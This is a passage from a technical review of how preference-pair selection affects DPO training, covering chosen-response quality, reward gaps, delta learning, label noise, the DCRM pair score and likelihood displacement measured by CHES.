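Pan and colleagues also prove that a step of gradient descent on the DPO loss does not change the probability of a response that never occurs in the dataset. If a response does occur, its probability rises when it wins its comparisons more often than the policy currently predicts, and falls when it wins them less often. They conclude that DPO cannot raise the probability of excellent responses that the dataset lacks.

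The proof treats the policy as a table in which training can adjust the probability of each response separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all responses, so training on "Ten to twelve minutes" also changes the probability of "About eleven minutes". If the theorem applied literally to networks, DPO could not improve a model's answers to new prompts, since the dataset contains no responses to them.

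A network's outputs can go far beyond the examples in its training data. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on responses with different numbers of bold section headings. Before training, the model averaged 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
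| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three headings to two turned nearly every word into a heading, although no response in that dataset had more than three. It had learned that more headings were better, and nothing in the data indicated an upper limit. Training can make a type of good answer more likely even when the dataset has no examples of it, but this depends on how the network generalizes.

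### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They gathered five responses to each prompt, scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork-Reward-Gemma, and ranked them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then used DPO to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, starting from the version without any preference training.

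The table shows average rewards for UltraFeedback and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for both datasets. Before DPO, the model's win rate was 12.7%.

| Chosen / rejected | Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best / worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best / low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
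| Best / high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Improving the chosen response from "low" to "best" raised the win rate by 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 points on Open Assistant 2. Making the rejected response worse, from "high" to "worst", raised it by 2.9 and 1.3 points. On UltraFeedback, a one-point change in the chosen response's reward affected the win rate about five times as much as a one-point change in the rejected response's reward. All seven UltraFeedback datasets contain the same prompts, so the arbitrary constant in each prompt's rewards cancels in these comparisons.

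Pan and colleagues write that performance showed no steady trend as the rejected response changed, which is true for Open Assistant 2 but not for UltraFeedback. On UltraFeedback, the win rate rose each time the rejected response got worse. Scores also rose on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, though all of these gains were small.

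The size of the gap cannot explain the results. Pairing the best response with the second best gave a gap of 2.3 points and a win rate of 33.6%. Pairing the second best with the worst gave a gap of 5.3 points but a win rate of only 30.9%.

### Changing only the gap

In a stricter test, Pan and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, combining large or small gaps with better or worse responses. They then swapped rejected responses between datasets, which changed the gap but not the chosen responses.

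| Dataset | Chosen reward | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better responses, large gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen responses, smaller gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Worse responses, large gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Better responses, small gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same chosen responses, larger gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Worse responses, small gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

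When the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was nearly constant, better responses raised the win rate by 8.7 points in the datasets with large gaps and by 7.1 points in those with small gaps. A larger gap with the same chosen responses raised the win rate by only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Pan and colleagues also report gains of 3.0 to 4.6 points from larger gaps, but in those comparisons the datasets with larger gaps also had better chosen responses.

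Because the gap is held constant, the rejected responses improve along with the chosen ones, so the gains of 7.1 and 8.7 points measure the effect of improving both. In the earlier experiment, improving only the rejected responses slightly lowered the win rate, so the gains probably come from the better chosen responses.

Large quality gaps between paired responses often seem useful, perhaps because they tend to come with a better preferred response. Developers commonly sample several responses to a prompt and pair the best with the worst. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes this procedure for a Japanese family of models, with a judge model scoring most responses from 1 to 10. Sampling more responses widens the gap, but it also raises the quality of the best one. Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well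 as pairing it with the worst.

### High scores and moderate gaps

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, started from the same Tülu 3 model but scored responses with a different model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that graded each one from 0 to 9. They used 30,000 pairs in each training run. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored 8 or more gave an average result across several benchmarks 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. Both groups had the same mix of score gaps between chosen and rejected responses. This agrees with Pan and colleagues' results.

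He and colleagues found that pairs with a gap of 2 or 3 did better than pairs with a gap of 1, by 1.29 points, and better than pairs with a gap of 4 or more, by 5.42 points. They suggest that small gaps are noisy and that large ones make the task too easy. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, however, pairs with the largest gaps did slightly better than the rest.

The pairs with large gaps in He and colleagues' experiment may have done badly because of their prompts. Pan and colleagues used the same prompts for every gap, whereas He and colleagues grouped existing pairs by gap. On a scale from 0 to 9, a gap of 4 or more requires a rejected response that scored 5 or less, so these pairs come from prompts on which at least one response was poor. In a separate test, He and colleagues found that prompts whose responses all had similar scores made better training data than prompts with widely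 varying scores, by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 points on ArenaHard.

He and colleagues then combined their findings in a dataset of 14,000 pairs, adding one change at a time and keeping the number of pairs constant.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 |
| Ordinary pairs | 40.37 |
| + the judge grades each response separately | 42.15 |
| + moderate gaps | 42.60 |
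| + high-scoring responses | 43.96 |
| + one response from Tülu 3 and one from another model | 44.61 |
| + prompts on which scores vary little | 45.68 |

Together, the changes added 5.3 points. Choosing moderate gaps added the least, 0.45 points, while high-scoring responses added 1.36. These amounts depend on the order in which the researchers made the changes, so they do not rank the changes exactly.

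### Responses from the model itself

If the chosen response matters most, a developer might leave out the rejected one and use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good responses. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO is nearly equivalent to SFT when the chosen responses are fixed, the policy writes the rejected responses as it trains, and $\beta$ is small. Lowering the probability of responses sampled randomly from the policy has no effect on average, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. Training therefore pushes the policy towards the chosen responses and, more weakly, towards the reference model.

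Their experiment supports this. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the best responses gave a win rate of 35.8%, and this form of DPO gave 37.6%. On Open Assistant 2, the win rates were 18.7% and 19.0%.

He and colleagues got a very different result in an experiment that looks similar. They used high-scoring responses from other models as chosen responses and low-scoring responses from Tülu 3 as rejected ones. DPO on these pairs slightly lowered the model's average score on three benchmarks, from 16.9 to 15.9. When responses from Tülu 3 could be either chosen or rejected, the average after DPO was 29.4.

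One likely explanation is that the rejected responses in the second experiment were fixed. When the policy writes new rejected responses throughout training, they become more like the chosen ones as it improves, and the training signal weakens. Fixed responses from the original model always differ from the chosen ones in the same ways. Even a trivial difference, such as a favorite opening phrase, remains a reliable sign of which response is chosen, and DPO can keep training the model to exaggerate it. He and colleagues also suspect that the model learned superficial patterns of this kind.

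A small share of the model's own responses can still help. When Pan and colleagues included them in 10% of the pairs, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% if the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% if they were poor.

### Pairs of weak responses

Geng and colleagues argue that pairs of poor responses can be valuable, although these results might suggest that they are nearly worthless. According to their delta learning hypothesis, a model can learn from two responses that are no better than its own, as long as the chosen one is better than the rejected one in a way that carries over to other responses.

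To test this, they removed from UltraFeedback all responses by models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better and trained two Llama models on the remaining pairs. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Imitating the weak chosen responses made both models worse, but DPO on the same responses made them slightly better. In another experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model was trained to prefer its own responses to those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Its average rose by 0.4 points, even though the chosen responses were no better than what it already wrote. Reversing the labels lowered the average by 0.7 points. Geng and colleagues also prove, for logistic regression, that the difference between two weak teachers can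 probably improve a stronger student even if each teacher alone would mislead it.

In their largest test, they used the same starting model and the same 271,000 prompts as Tülu 3, but replaced the strong models' responses and GPT-4o's labels. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen response and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, with no judge. The resulting model matched the original Tülu 3 on average across 11 benchmarks. They conclude that chosen responses only need to be about as good as the starting model's, and that beyond that threshold, the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses matters most.

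This seems to contradict the results of Pan and colleagues, and the starting model cannot explain the difference, because both groups used the same one. But Pan and colleagues' data also contain evidence for delta learning. Training the model to prefer the second-worst of five responses to the worst doubled its win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. That increase is more than half of the gain from training it to prefer the best response to the worst.

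The two groups also emphasize different measures. Pan and colleagues found large effects of chosen quality on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares chat responses. On their four other benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and truthfulness, the best chosen responses beat the second-worst by an average of only 2.9 points. Geng and colleagues mostly used benchmarks of this second type. Responses from strong models may mainly teach a style that judges like, which weak responses cannot provide.

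### Small gaps and unreliable labels

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of absolute quality with UltraFeedback pairs in which both responses had the same score. One dataset contained 2,000 high-scoring pairs and the other 2,000 low-scoring pairs. After DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-controlled win rate of 2.7% with the high-scoring pairs and 2.9% with the low-scoring pairs. For Mistral 7B, the win rates were 4.2% and 3.3%. Pang and colleagues conclude that absolute quality matters much less than the difference between the two responses' scores.

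Pairs with equal scores are a poor test of this, because their labels are close to arbitrary. In the formula for the best policy, the ratio of chosen to rejected responses would be close to 1, so the policy would barely change. The models' win rates before DPO were 3.7% and 2.4%, so there was little learning for quality to influence. The result shows that DPO needs some difference between the responses, as Pan and colleagues also say, but it doesn't show how much quality matters once there is a difference.

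Pang and colleagues also divided UltraFeedback into three parts by the size of the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Larger gaps gave better results. But a large gap on a limited scale requires a fairly high score for the chosen response, so the improvement could come from either the gap or the quality of the chosen response.

Small gaps can also harm DPO. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' implicit rewards, so it can fall while both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls more. This happens more easily when the responses are very similar. Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps, and then SFT on the chosen responses of the other 7,387 pairs. The Llama model's length-controlled win rate rose from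 9.4% with ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but its win rate on ArenaHard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. When they used SFT for about half of all pairs, the length-controlled win rate dropped to 3.8%.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, give another argument for large gaps. If a share $p$ of annotators would prefer the chosen response, a single label records only the majority's choice and hides the minority. They compare the loss from such a label with the loss from the full spread of opinion, and derive a mean squared error of

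$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p)+(1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\Big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the reward model's probability that the chosen response is better. The first factor is small when nearly all annotators agree on every pair. Lin and colleagues therefore train a reward model on the full dataset and keep the pairs with the largest preference difference, their term for the absolute value of a pair's reward margin.

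The derivation multiplies the two factors as if they were independent, but both depend on the reward margin. For a single pair with margin $m$ and a reward model that predicts $p$ correctly, the difference between the two losses is $(1-\sigma(m))\,m$. This difference is zero when the margin is zero, peaks at 0.28 when the margin is about 1.3, and falls to 0.03 when the margin is 5. By this measure, pairs with zero margin are as harmless as pairs with a very large margin, so the theory gives little reason to remove the zero-margin pairs.

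The filter worked in practice. Lin and colleagues trained reward models on filtered versions of HH-RLHF and used these models for reinforcement learning. They then had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies' responses with the chosen responses in the test set.

| Model | Full data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
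| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The subsets have an advantage because each of their scores is the best from several subset sizes. A random subset beat the full data by 4.5 points with Mistral, so differences of that size may be due to chance. The filtered subsets still won in all four cases. They did best with 40% to 60% of the pairs, and Lin and colleagues think stricter filtering left too little variety.

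Cleaner labels are a likely reason for the gain. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest preference difference, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest. The filter therefore removed many pairs whose labels were little better than chance. It still misses some wrong labels because it ignores the sign of the margin, so it keeps pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response much higher than the chosen one.

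### How far the findings conflict

| Study | Starting model | Measure of quality | Same prompts for every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | reward model with 27 billion parameters | yes |
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B, Llama 3 | mainly the size of the model that wrote the response | yes |
| He and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | judge model, 0 to 9 | no |
| Pang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | ratings in UltraFeedback | no |
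| Lin and colleagues | OpenLLaMA 3B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | reward model trained on HH-RLHF | no |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because label reliability varies with the gap in some datasets but not in others. In HH-RLHF, a small gap often means an unreliable label, so removing pairs with small gaps also removes many unreliable labels. In the datasets of Pan and colleagues, the same reward model's scores determined both the gap and which response was labeled as chosen, and even pairs with small gaps had consistent labels. A developer with noisy human labels could therefore gain a lot by removing pairs with small gaps, even if the gap itself matters little.

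The studies also cover different ranges of gaps. When Pan and colleagues changed only the gap on UltraFeedback, the smallest average gap was 1.34. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 79% of annotators would prefer the chosen response at that gap. Their finding that the gap hardly matters therefore applies to responses that already differ clearly, and it is compatible with the poor results of Pang and colleagues at a gap of zero. The gaps in other studies are harder to compare, because a point on a judge's scale from 0 to 9 is not the same as a point of reward.

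Studies disagree about which scorer works better. Pan and colleagues compared their reward model with a judge model on 10,000 prompts where the two ranked responses differently, and got better results from the reward model's selection. When He and colleagues compared the same reward model with their 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, the judge's labels led to an average score 1.4 points higher. But high-scoring chosen responses improved results with both scorers, so that finding probably does not depend on which of the two is used. It may still depend on preferences that the scorers share with the judge models used in the final evaluation.

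### Prompts that limit the responses

Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, improved the prompts to get better chosen responses, whereas developers usually sample more responses or use a stronger model. If a prompt asks for a summary of an article but leaves out the article, no model can answer it well, and even the best of many responses will be poor.

In one experiment, 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts were graded for qualities such as clarity and completeness, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered each one several times. The best responses to good prompts got higher rewards than the best responses to poor prompts, and the same was true of the worst responses. Some of this difference could come from the reward model rather than the responses, because the rewards were compared across different prompts.

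Training results are stronger evidence. For each of 32,000 prompts, Lee and colleagues sampled two responses from the model they were about to train. If either response's reward fell below a threshold, GPT-4o criticized the prompt on seven criteria and rewrote it, and the model answered again. They repeated this up to three times. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval after training on the original and the rewritten prompts. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

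| Model and method | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 11.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 15.9% | 20.3% |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 13.0% | 14.6% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 16.8% | 17.4% |

The gains were large for Llama and small for Mistral. Llama's gain with DPO shrank to 2.2 points when a different reward model assigned the labels. Human evaluators judged that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task, so some of the improvement may come from the changed tasks in the rest.

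Repairing weak prompts worked better than deleting them. With Llama and DPO, filtering out prompts by reward lowered the win rate from 11.9% to 9.0%. He et al. did improve results by selecting prompts, but they chose prompts whose responses had similar scores and kept the number of pairs constant. A low reward can come from a hard prompt as well as a badly written one, and filtering by reward removes both.

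## Scores computed from the text of the two responses

Experiments that vary the responses need a new training run for every version of the dataset. A score computed from the two responses would take much less compute, and developers could use it to choose individual pairs before training. The score must use more than the label, because two responses usually differ in many ways and the model learns from all of them.

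### How irrelevant differences enter training

In the egg pair, the chosen response gives the right time, adds a tip about cold water and is more than three times as long as the rejected one. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives what DPO does with such a pair in a simplified policy that gives each feature of a response a weight. Let $\delta$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. One training step changes the weights $v$ by

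$$\Delta v=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,v^\top\delta)\,\delta$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The factor $\sigma(-\beta v^\top\delta)$ starts at one half and shrinks as the policy learns the pair, but the step always follows the whole difference $\delta$. It therefore raises the weight on length along with the weight on correctness.

Over many pairs, an irrelevant difference can cancel out if it favors the rejected response as often as the chosen one. If it doesn't cancel out, more data from the same source will not help. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two causes of this problem. Chosen responses may have more of the irrelevant trait on average, or the trait may tend to accompany real improvements, for example if more accurate answers also have more headings.

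*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) reports the effect in two small experiments. In the first, Gemma 2 9B wrote the chosen response to each of 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the weaker Mistral 7B wrote the rejected one. DPO on these pairs lowered Llama 2 7B's AlpacaEval win rate (not adjusted for length) from 10.4% to 9.0%. Five of the ten tokens that became most frequent in Llama's answers belonged to emojis, and most of the others were formatting marks. Gemma had also used these tokens more than Mistral.

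The second experiment used school mathematics problems, with human solutions as the chosen responses and Llama 2's own solutions as the rejected ones. The trained model repeated sentences full of meaningless calculations, and its accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

### Measures of difference

Shen and colleagues used the similarity of two responses' embeddings to measure how much the responses differ, but this measure hardly helped to select pairs for models with a billion or more parameters. One likely reason is that general embeddings represent topic better than quality. For example, "Boil it for ten minutes" and "Boil it for four minutes" are close in meaning, but only the first gives an egg a hard yolk. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compared people's written opinions with statements that the same people had rated. The similarity between opinion and statement tracked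 the ratings better when it was computed with an embedding tuned to preferences than with a general one. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that neither length nor semantic similarity separates chosen from rejected responses.

Token edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. If every word and full stop counts as a token, the egg responses have 17 and 5 tokens and an edit distance of 15. The smaller the distance, the fewer irrelevant differences a pair can contain. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes creating pairs with a small distance by having a stronger model revise a response from the model in training. The revision is the chosen response and the original is the rejected one.

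The difference in log-probability compares how likely the reference model is to write each response. If the log-probabilities of the egg responses are −24 and −10, the difference is 14. Two responses can share few words and still be about equally probable, so this measure provides information that edit distance does not.

Of these scores, only the reward margin indicates which response is better. Djuhera and colleagues found that the rejected response scored at least as high as the chosen one in 20% to 30% of pairs in popular datasets. A large margin does not guarantee a useful pair, because much of its apparent benefit can come from higher-quality chosen responses or more reliable labels.

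### Distance-calibrated reward margin

Huang and Goyal combine the last three measures into one score, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM):

$$\mathrm{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward margin, $e_\Delta$ is the token edit distance, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference in log-probability under the reference model. The 1 keeps the denominator away from zero. The numerator is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response wins, minus one half, so it is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label. Huang and Goyal treat the margin as a measure of the differences worth learning and the two distances as a measure of all differences, so a high ratio means that much of what the policy trains on is useful.

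The egg pair has a margin of 1.5, which gives a numerator of 0.318. The denominator is 15 + 14 + 1 = 30, so its DCRM is 0.011. If the chosen response were "Ten minutes is enough," it would differ from "Four minutes is enough" by one token. If the difference in log-probability were also 1 and the margin fell to 1.2, DCRM would be 0.269/3, or 0.090. That is more than eight times the original score, even though the chosen response no longer has the useful tip about cold water.

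### Datasets with high and low DCRM

Huang and Goyal compared three ways of building a dataset from the UltraFeedback prompts. In the first, one model writes five responses to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM selects the best and the worst. In the second, two models write one response each, and ArmoRM selects the better one. The third also uses responses from two models but always labels the stronger model's response as chosen.

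The table shows results for Llama 2 7B, which had a length-controlled win rate of 12.6% on AlpacaEval before training. DCRM is multiplied by 100,000.

| Source of responses | Labels | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Reward margin | DCRM | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B itself | reward model | 427 | 32 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | reward model | 370 | 92 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
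| Llama 3 8B | reward model | 427 | 74 | 0.020 | 1.82 | 19.6% |
| Mistral 7B | reward model | 526 | 159 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | reward model | 542 | 226 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B | Gemma always chosen | 490 | 212 | 0.022 | 2.08 | 14.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B | Gemma always chosen | 542 | 226 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

The two datasets of Gemma and Mistral responses contain the same pairs and differ only in their labels. ArmoRM scored Gemma's response higher in about 70% of the pairs, so always labeling Gemma's response as the preferred one reverses about 30% of ArmoRM's labels and halves the average margin. The lower win rate is therefore evidence about the effect of the labels and can't be attributed to the distance between responses.

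The DCRM of a dataset is the average of its pairs' scores, which can be very different from the result of applying the formula to the average distances and margin. For Llama 2's own responses, the averages in the table would give 1.5, but the average of the pairs' scores is 4.54. Pairs with small distances strongly influence this average. If two pairs have the same margin and denominators of 10 and 1,000, the first contributes a hundred times as much as the second. A dataset can therefore get a high DCRM from a minority of very similar pairs.

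Across 13 ways of building the dataset, DCRM had a correlation of 0.59 with the gain in length-controlled win rate, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in the gains. The correlations for its parts were −0.51 for edit distance, −0.55 for the difference in log-probability and 0.43 for the reward margin. DCRM's lead over the log-probability difference is too small to mean much, because the comparison uses a few dozen trained models at most. DCRM's correlation with the gain was 0.49 on ArenaHard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations.

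The gains leveled off once DCRM passed 7.5 in the table's units. Huang and Goyal suspect that the reward model's limitations caused this. Among the datasets whose scores they list, only those made from the trained model's own responses scored that high, so the correlation may partly reflect a general advantage of on-policy data.

DCRM also ignores the absolute quality of the responses. Pan and colleagues found that quality matters most in the chosen response. Llama 3.2 1B reached a win rate of 22.8% when trained on its own responses, which had a DCRM of 7.53. It reached 27.8% when trained on responses from Llama 3 8B, which had a DCRM of 3.81, probably because the larger model wrote better answers.

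### Best-of-N² pairing

A developer who already has several responses to each prompt can choose the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the one with the largest margin. Huang and Goyal call this best-of-$N^2$ pairing, because $N$ responses from each of two models can form $N^2$ pairs. Comparing the pairs takes far less computation than sampling and scoring the responses.

The table compares the two selection rules by length-controlled win rate. The two sources were Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B for the Llama models, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for Gemma 2B.

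| Trained model | Source of responses | Largest margin | Highest DCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | itself | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | two models | 16.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | itself | 22.8% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | two models | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 2B | itself | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B | 23.0% | 26.7% |
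| Gemma 2B | two models | 24.4% | 26.1% |

Selecting pairs by DCRM did at least as well as selecting them by margin in all nine cases and raised the win rate by an average of 1.8 points. When all responses come from one model, higher-scoring chosen responses cannot explain this gain, because selecting by margin always takes the response with the highest reward as the chosen one, while selecting by DCRM sometimes takes one with a lower reward. These comparisons are therefore better evidence for taking distance into account than the correlation across datasets is.

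The reward margin is still needed. When Huang and Goyal trained Llama 2 on its own most similar responses, regardless of margin, the win rate was only 14.8%. The two distance measures are more interchangeable. Without the difference in log-probability, the win rate was 22.1%, and without edit distance it was 24.0%, higher than with the full score. A developer could use edit distance as the only distance measure to avoid running the reference model on responses from other sources.

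DCRM requires rewards for all the responses, so it doesn't help a developer decide which pairs human annotators should label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice as an experimental design problem, since labels cost much more than additional responses. It derives bounds on how well a DPO policy can do with a given choice of pairs, and uses them to look for informative comparisons.

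### Problems with the formula

The denominator of DCRM adds the edit distance, counted in tokens, to a difference in log-probability, though the two have no common unit. Huang and Goyal left both unscaled because they considered them similar in size, but for Llama 2's own responses the edit distance is 13 times as large, so it largely determines the score. Using base-2 instead of natural logarithms would increase the log-probability term by 44% and could change which pair scores highest.

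Long responses also tend to get lower scores, because both distances usually grow with length while the margin may not. If two essays had the same margin as the egg responses but ten times the distances, their DCRM would be about a tenth as high. A dataset of short answers could therefore look better than one of long, careful answers. This is less of a problem when choosing among responses to the same prompt, and selecting by DCRM did not make the trained models write less. Llama 2's answers averaged 1,561 characters after selection by DCRM and 1,530 after selection by margin.

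The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. ArmoRM's margins are mostly a few hundredths, and for such small values the numerator is about a quarter of the margin. With a reward model whose margins are 5 and 10, the numerators would be 0.493 and 0.49995, so DCRM would rank pairs almost entirely by distance. The effect of distance reverses when the margin is negative, meaning that the reward model scores the rejected response higher. Of two pairs with the same negative margin, the one with more differences gets the higher score, because a larger denominator moves a negative score closer to zero.

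Errors in the reward model's scores directly affect DCRM's numerator. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and judge models on responses altered to have particular traits. The models chose the more structured response 89.5% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in more than half of the comparisons that tested vagueness or jargon. *WorldPM* (2025) reports that, early in training, a reward model was right on 82% of pairs whose chosen response was longer but only 57% of pairs whose chosen response was shorter. Reliance on style declined with more data and larger models. If a reward model gives higher scores to responses with headings, DCRM counts a difference in headings as a desired difference in the numerator as well as a difference in the denominator.

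Setting separate limits on absolute quality, the score gap and length avoids some of these problems. For its helpfulness data, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes keeping prompts only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 and the worst scored at least 2 points lower. The developers also removed pairs in which one response had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. With separate limits, a very small distance cannot make up for a poor chosen response.

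### Chosen responses that become less probable

When two responses are very similar, DPO can make both of them less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". It can be harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same answer in other words.

The probability can also move to a response with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues trained small models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

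They trace this to hidden embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model computes at each position in a text and uses to predict the next token. If two responses have similar hidden embeddings, training that makes the rejected response less probable tends to do the same to the chosen one. Write $h_k^+$ for the embedding that the model uses to predict token $k$ of the chosen response, and $h_k^-$ for the same in the rejected response. Razin and colleagues show that the following term pushes the chosen response's log-probability down:

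$$\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^-_{k,k'}\langle h_k^+,h_{k'}^-\rangle-\sum_{k,k'}\alpha^+_{k,k'}\langle h_k^+,h_{k'}^+\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two embeddings are long and point in similar directions. The coefficients $\alpha$ depend on the model's errors in predicting the tokens, and they were mostly positive in the datasets that Razin and colleagues examined. Setting them all to 1 gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

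$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^+,\;\sum_{k'}h_{k'}^-\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_k^+\Big\|^2$$

Suppose each embedding has two numbers (real ones have hundreds or thousands) and the chosen response's embeddings add up to (3, 1). If the rejected response's embeddings add up to (4, 2), the inner product of the two sums is 14, the squared length of the chosen sum is 10, and CHES is 14 − 10 = 4. If the rejected sum is (1, 3), CHES is 6 − 10 = −4. DPO is expected to lower the chosen response's probability more in the first case.

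Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback by ranking the pairs by CHES and training on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The higher a group's CHES, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, though it rose in the groups with the lowest scores. The order was the same for all the models they tested. Neither edit distance nor the inner product of the two responses' last embeddings predicted the change.

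Length could explain some of this success, and the comparison did not include the difference in length alone as a score. The inner products are nearly always positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to CHES, and pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses. For filtering data, Razin and colleagues therefore use a version that averages the embeddings instead of summing them.

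They tried this filter on a task where the displacement did serious harm. They had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B write two responses to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then trained each model to prefer refusals. Because the models already refused most of the prompts, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

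Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES prevented the drop, as did keeping up to 15%. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen responses also prevented it, but the filter raised refusal rates more. The researchers had already labeled the responses as refusals or unsafe answers, so a developer could have filtered out many of the harmful pairs without CHES by removing those with two refusals or two unsafe answers. CHES is more useful when nobody knows in advance which kinds of responses are too similar.

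A high CHES suggests that DPO may make the chosen response less probable, but it is not a general measure of quality. DPO often improves chat models even while chosen responses become less probable. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses over a whole test set. Such a drop is riskier in mathematics, where few answers are correct and the lost probability will probably go to wrong ones.

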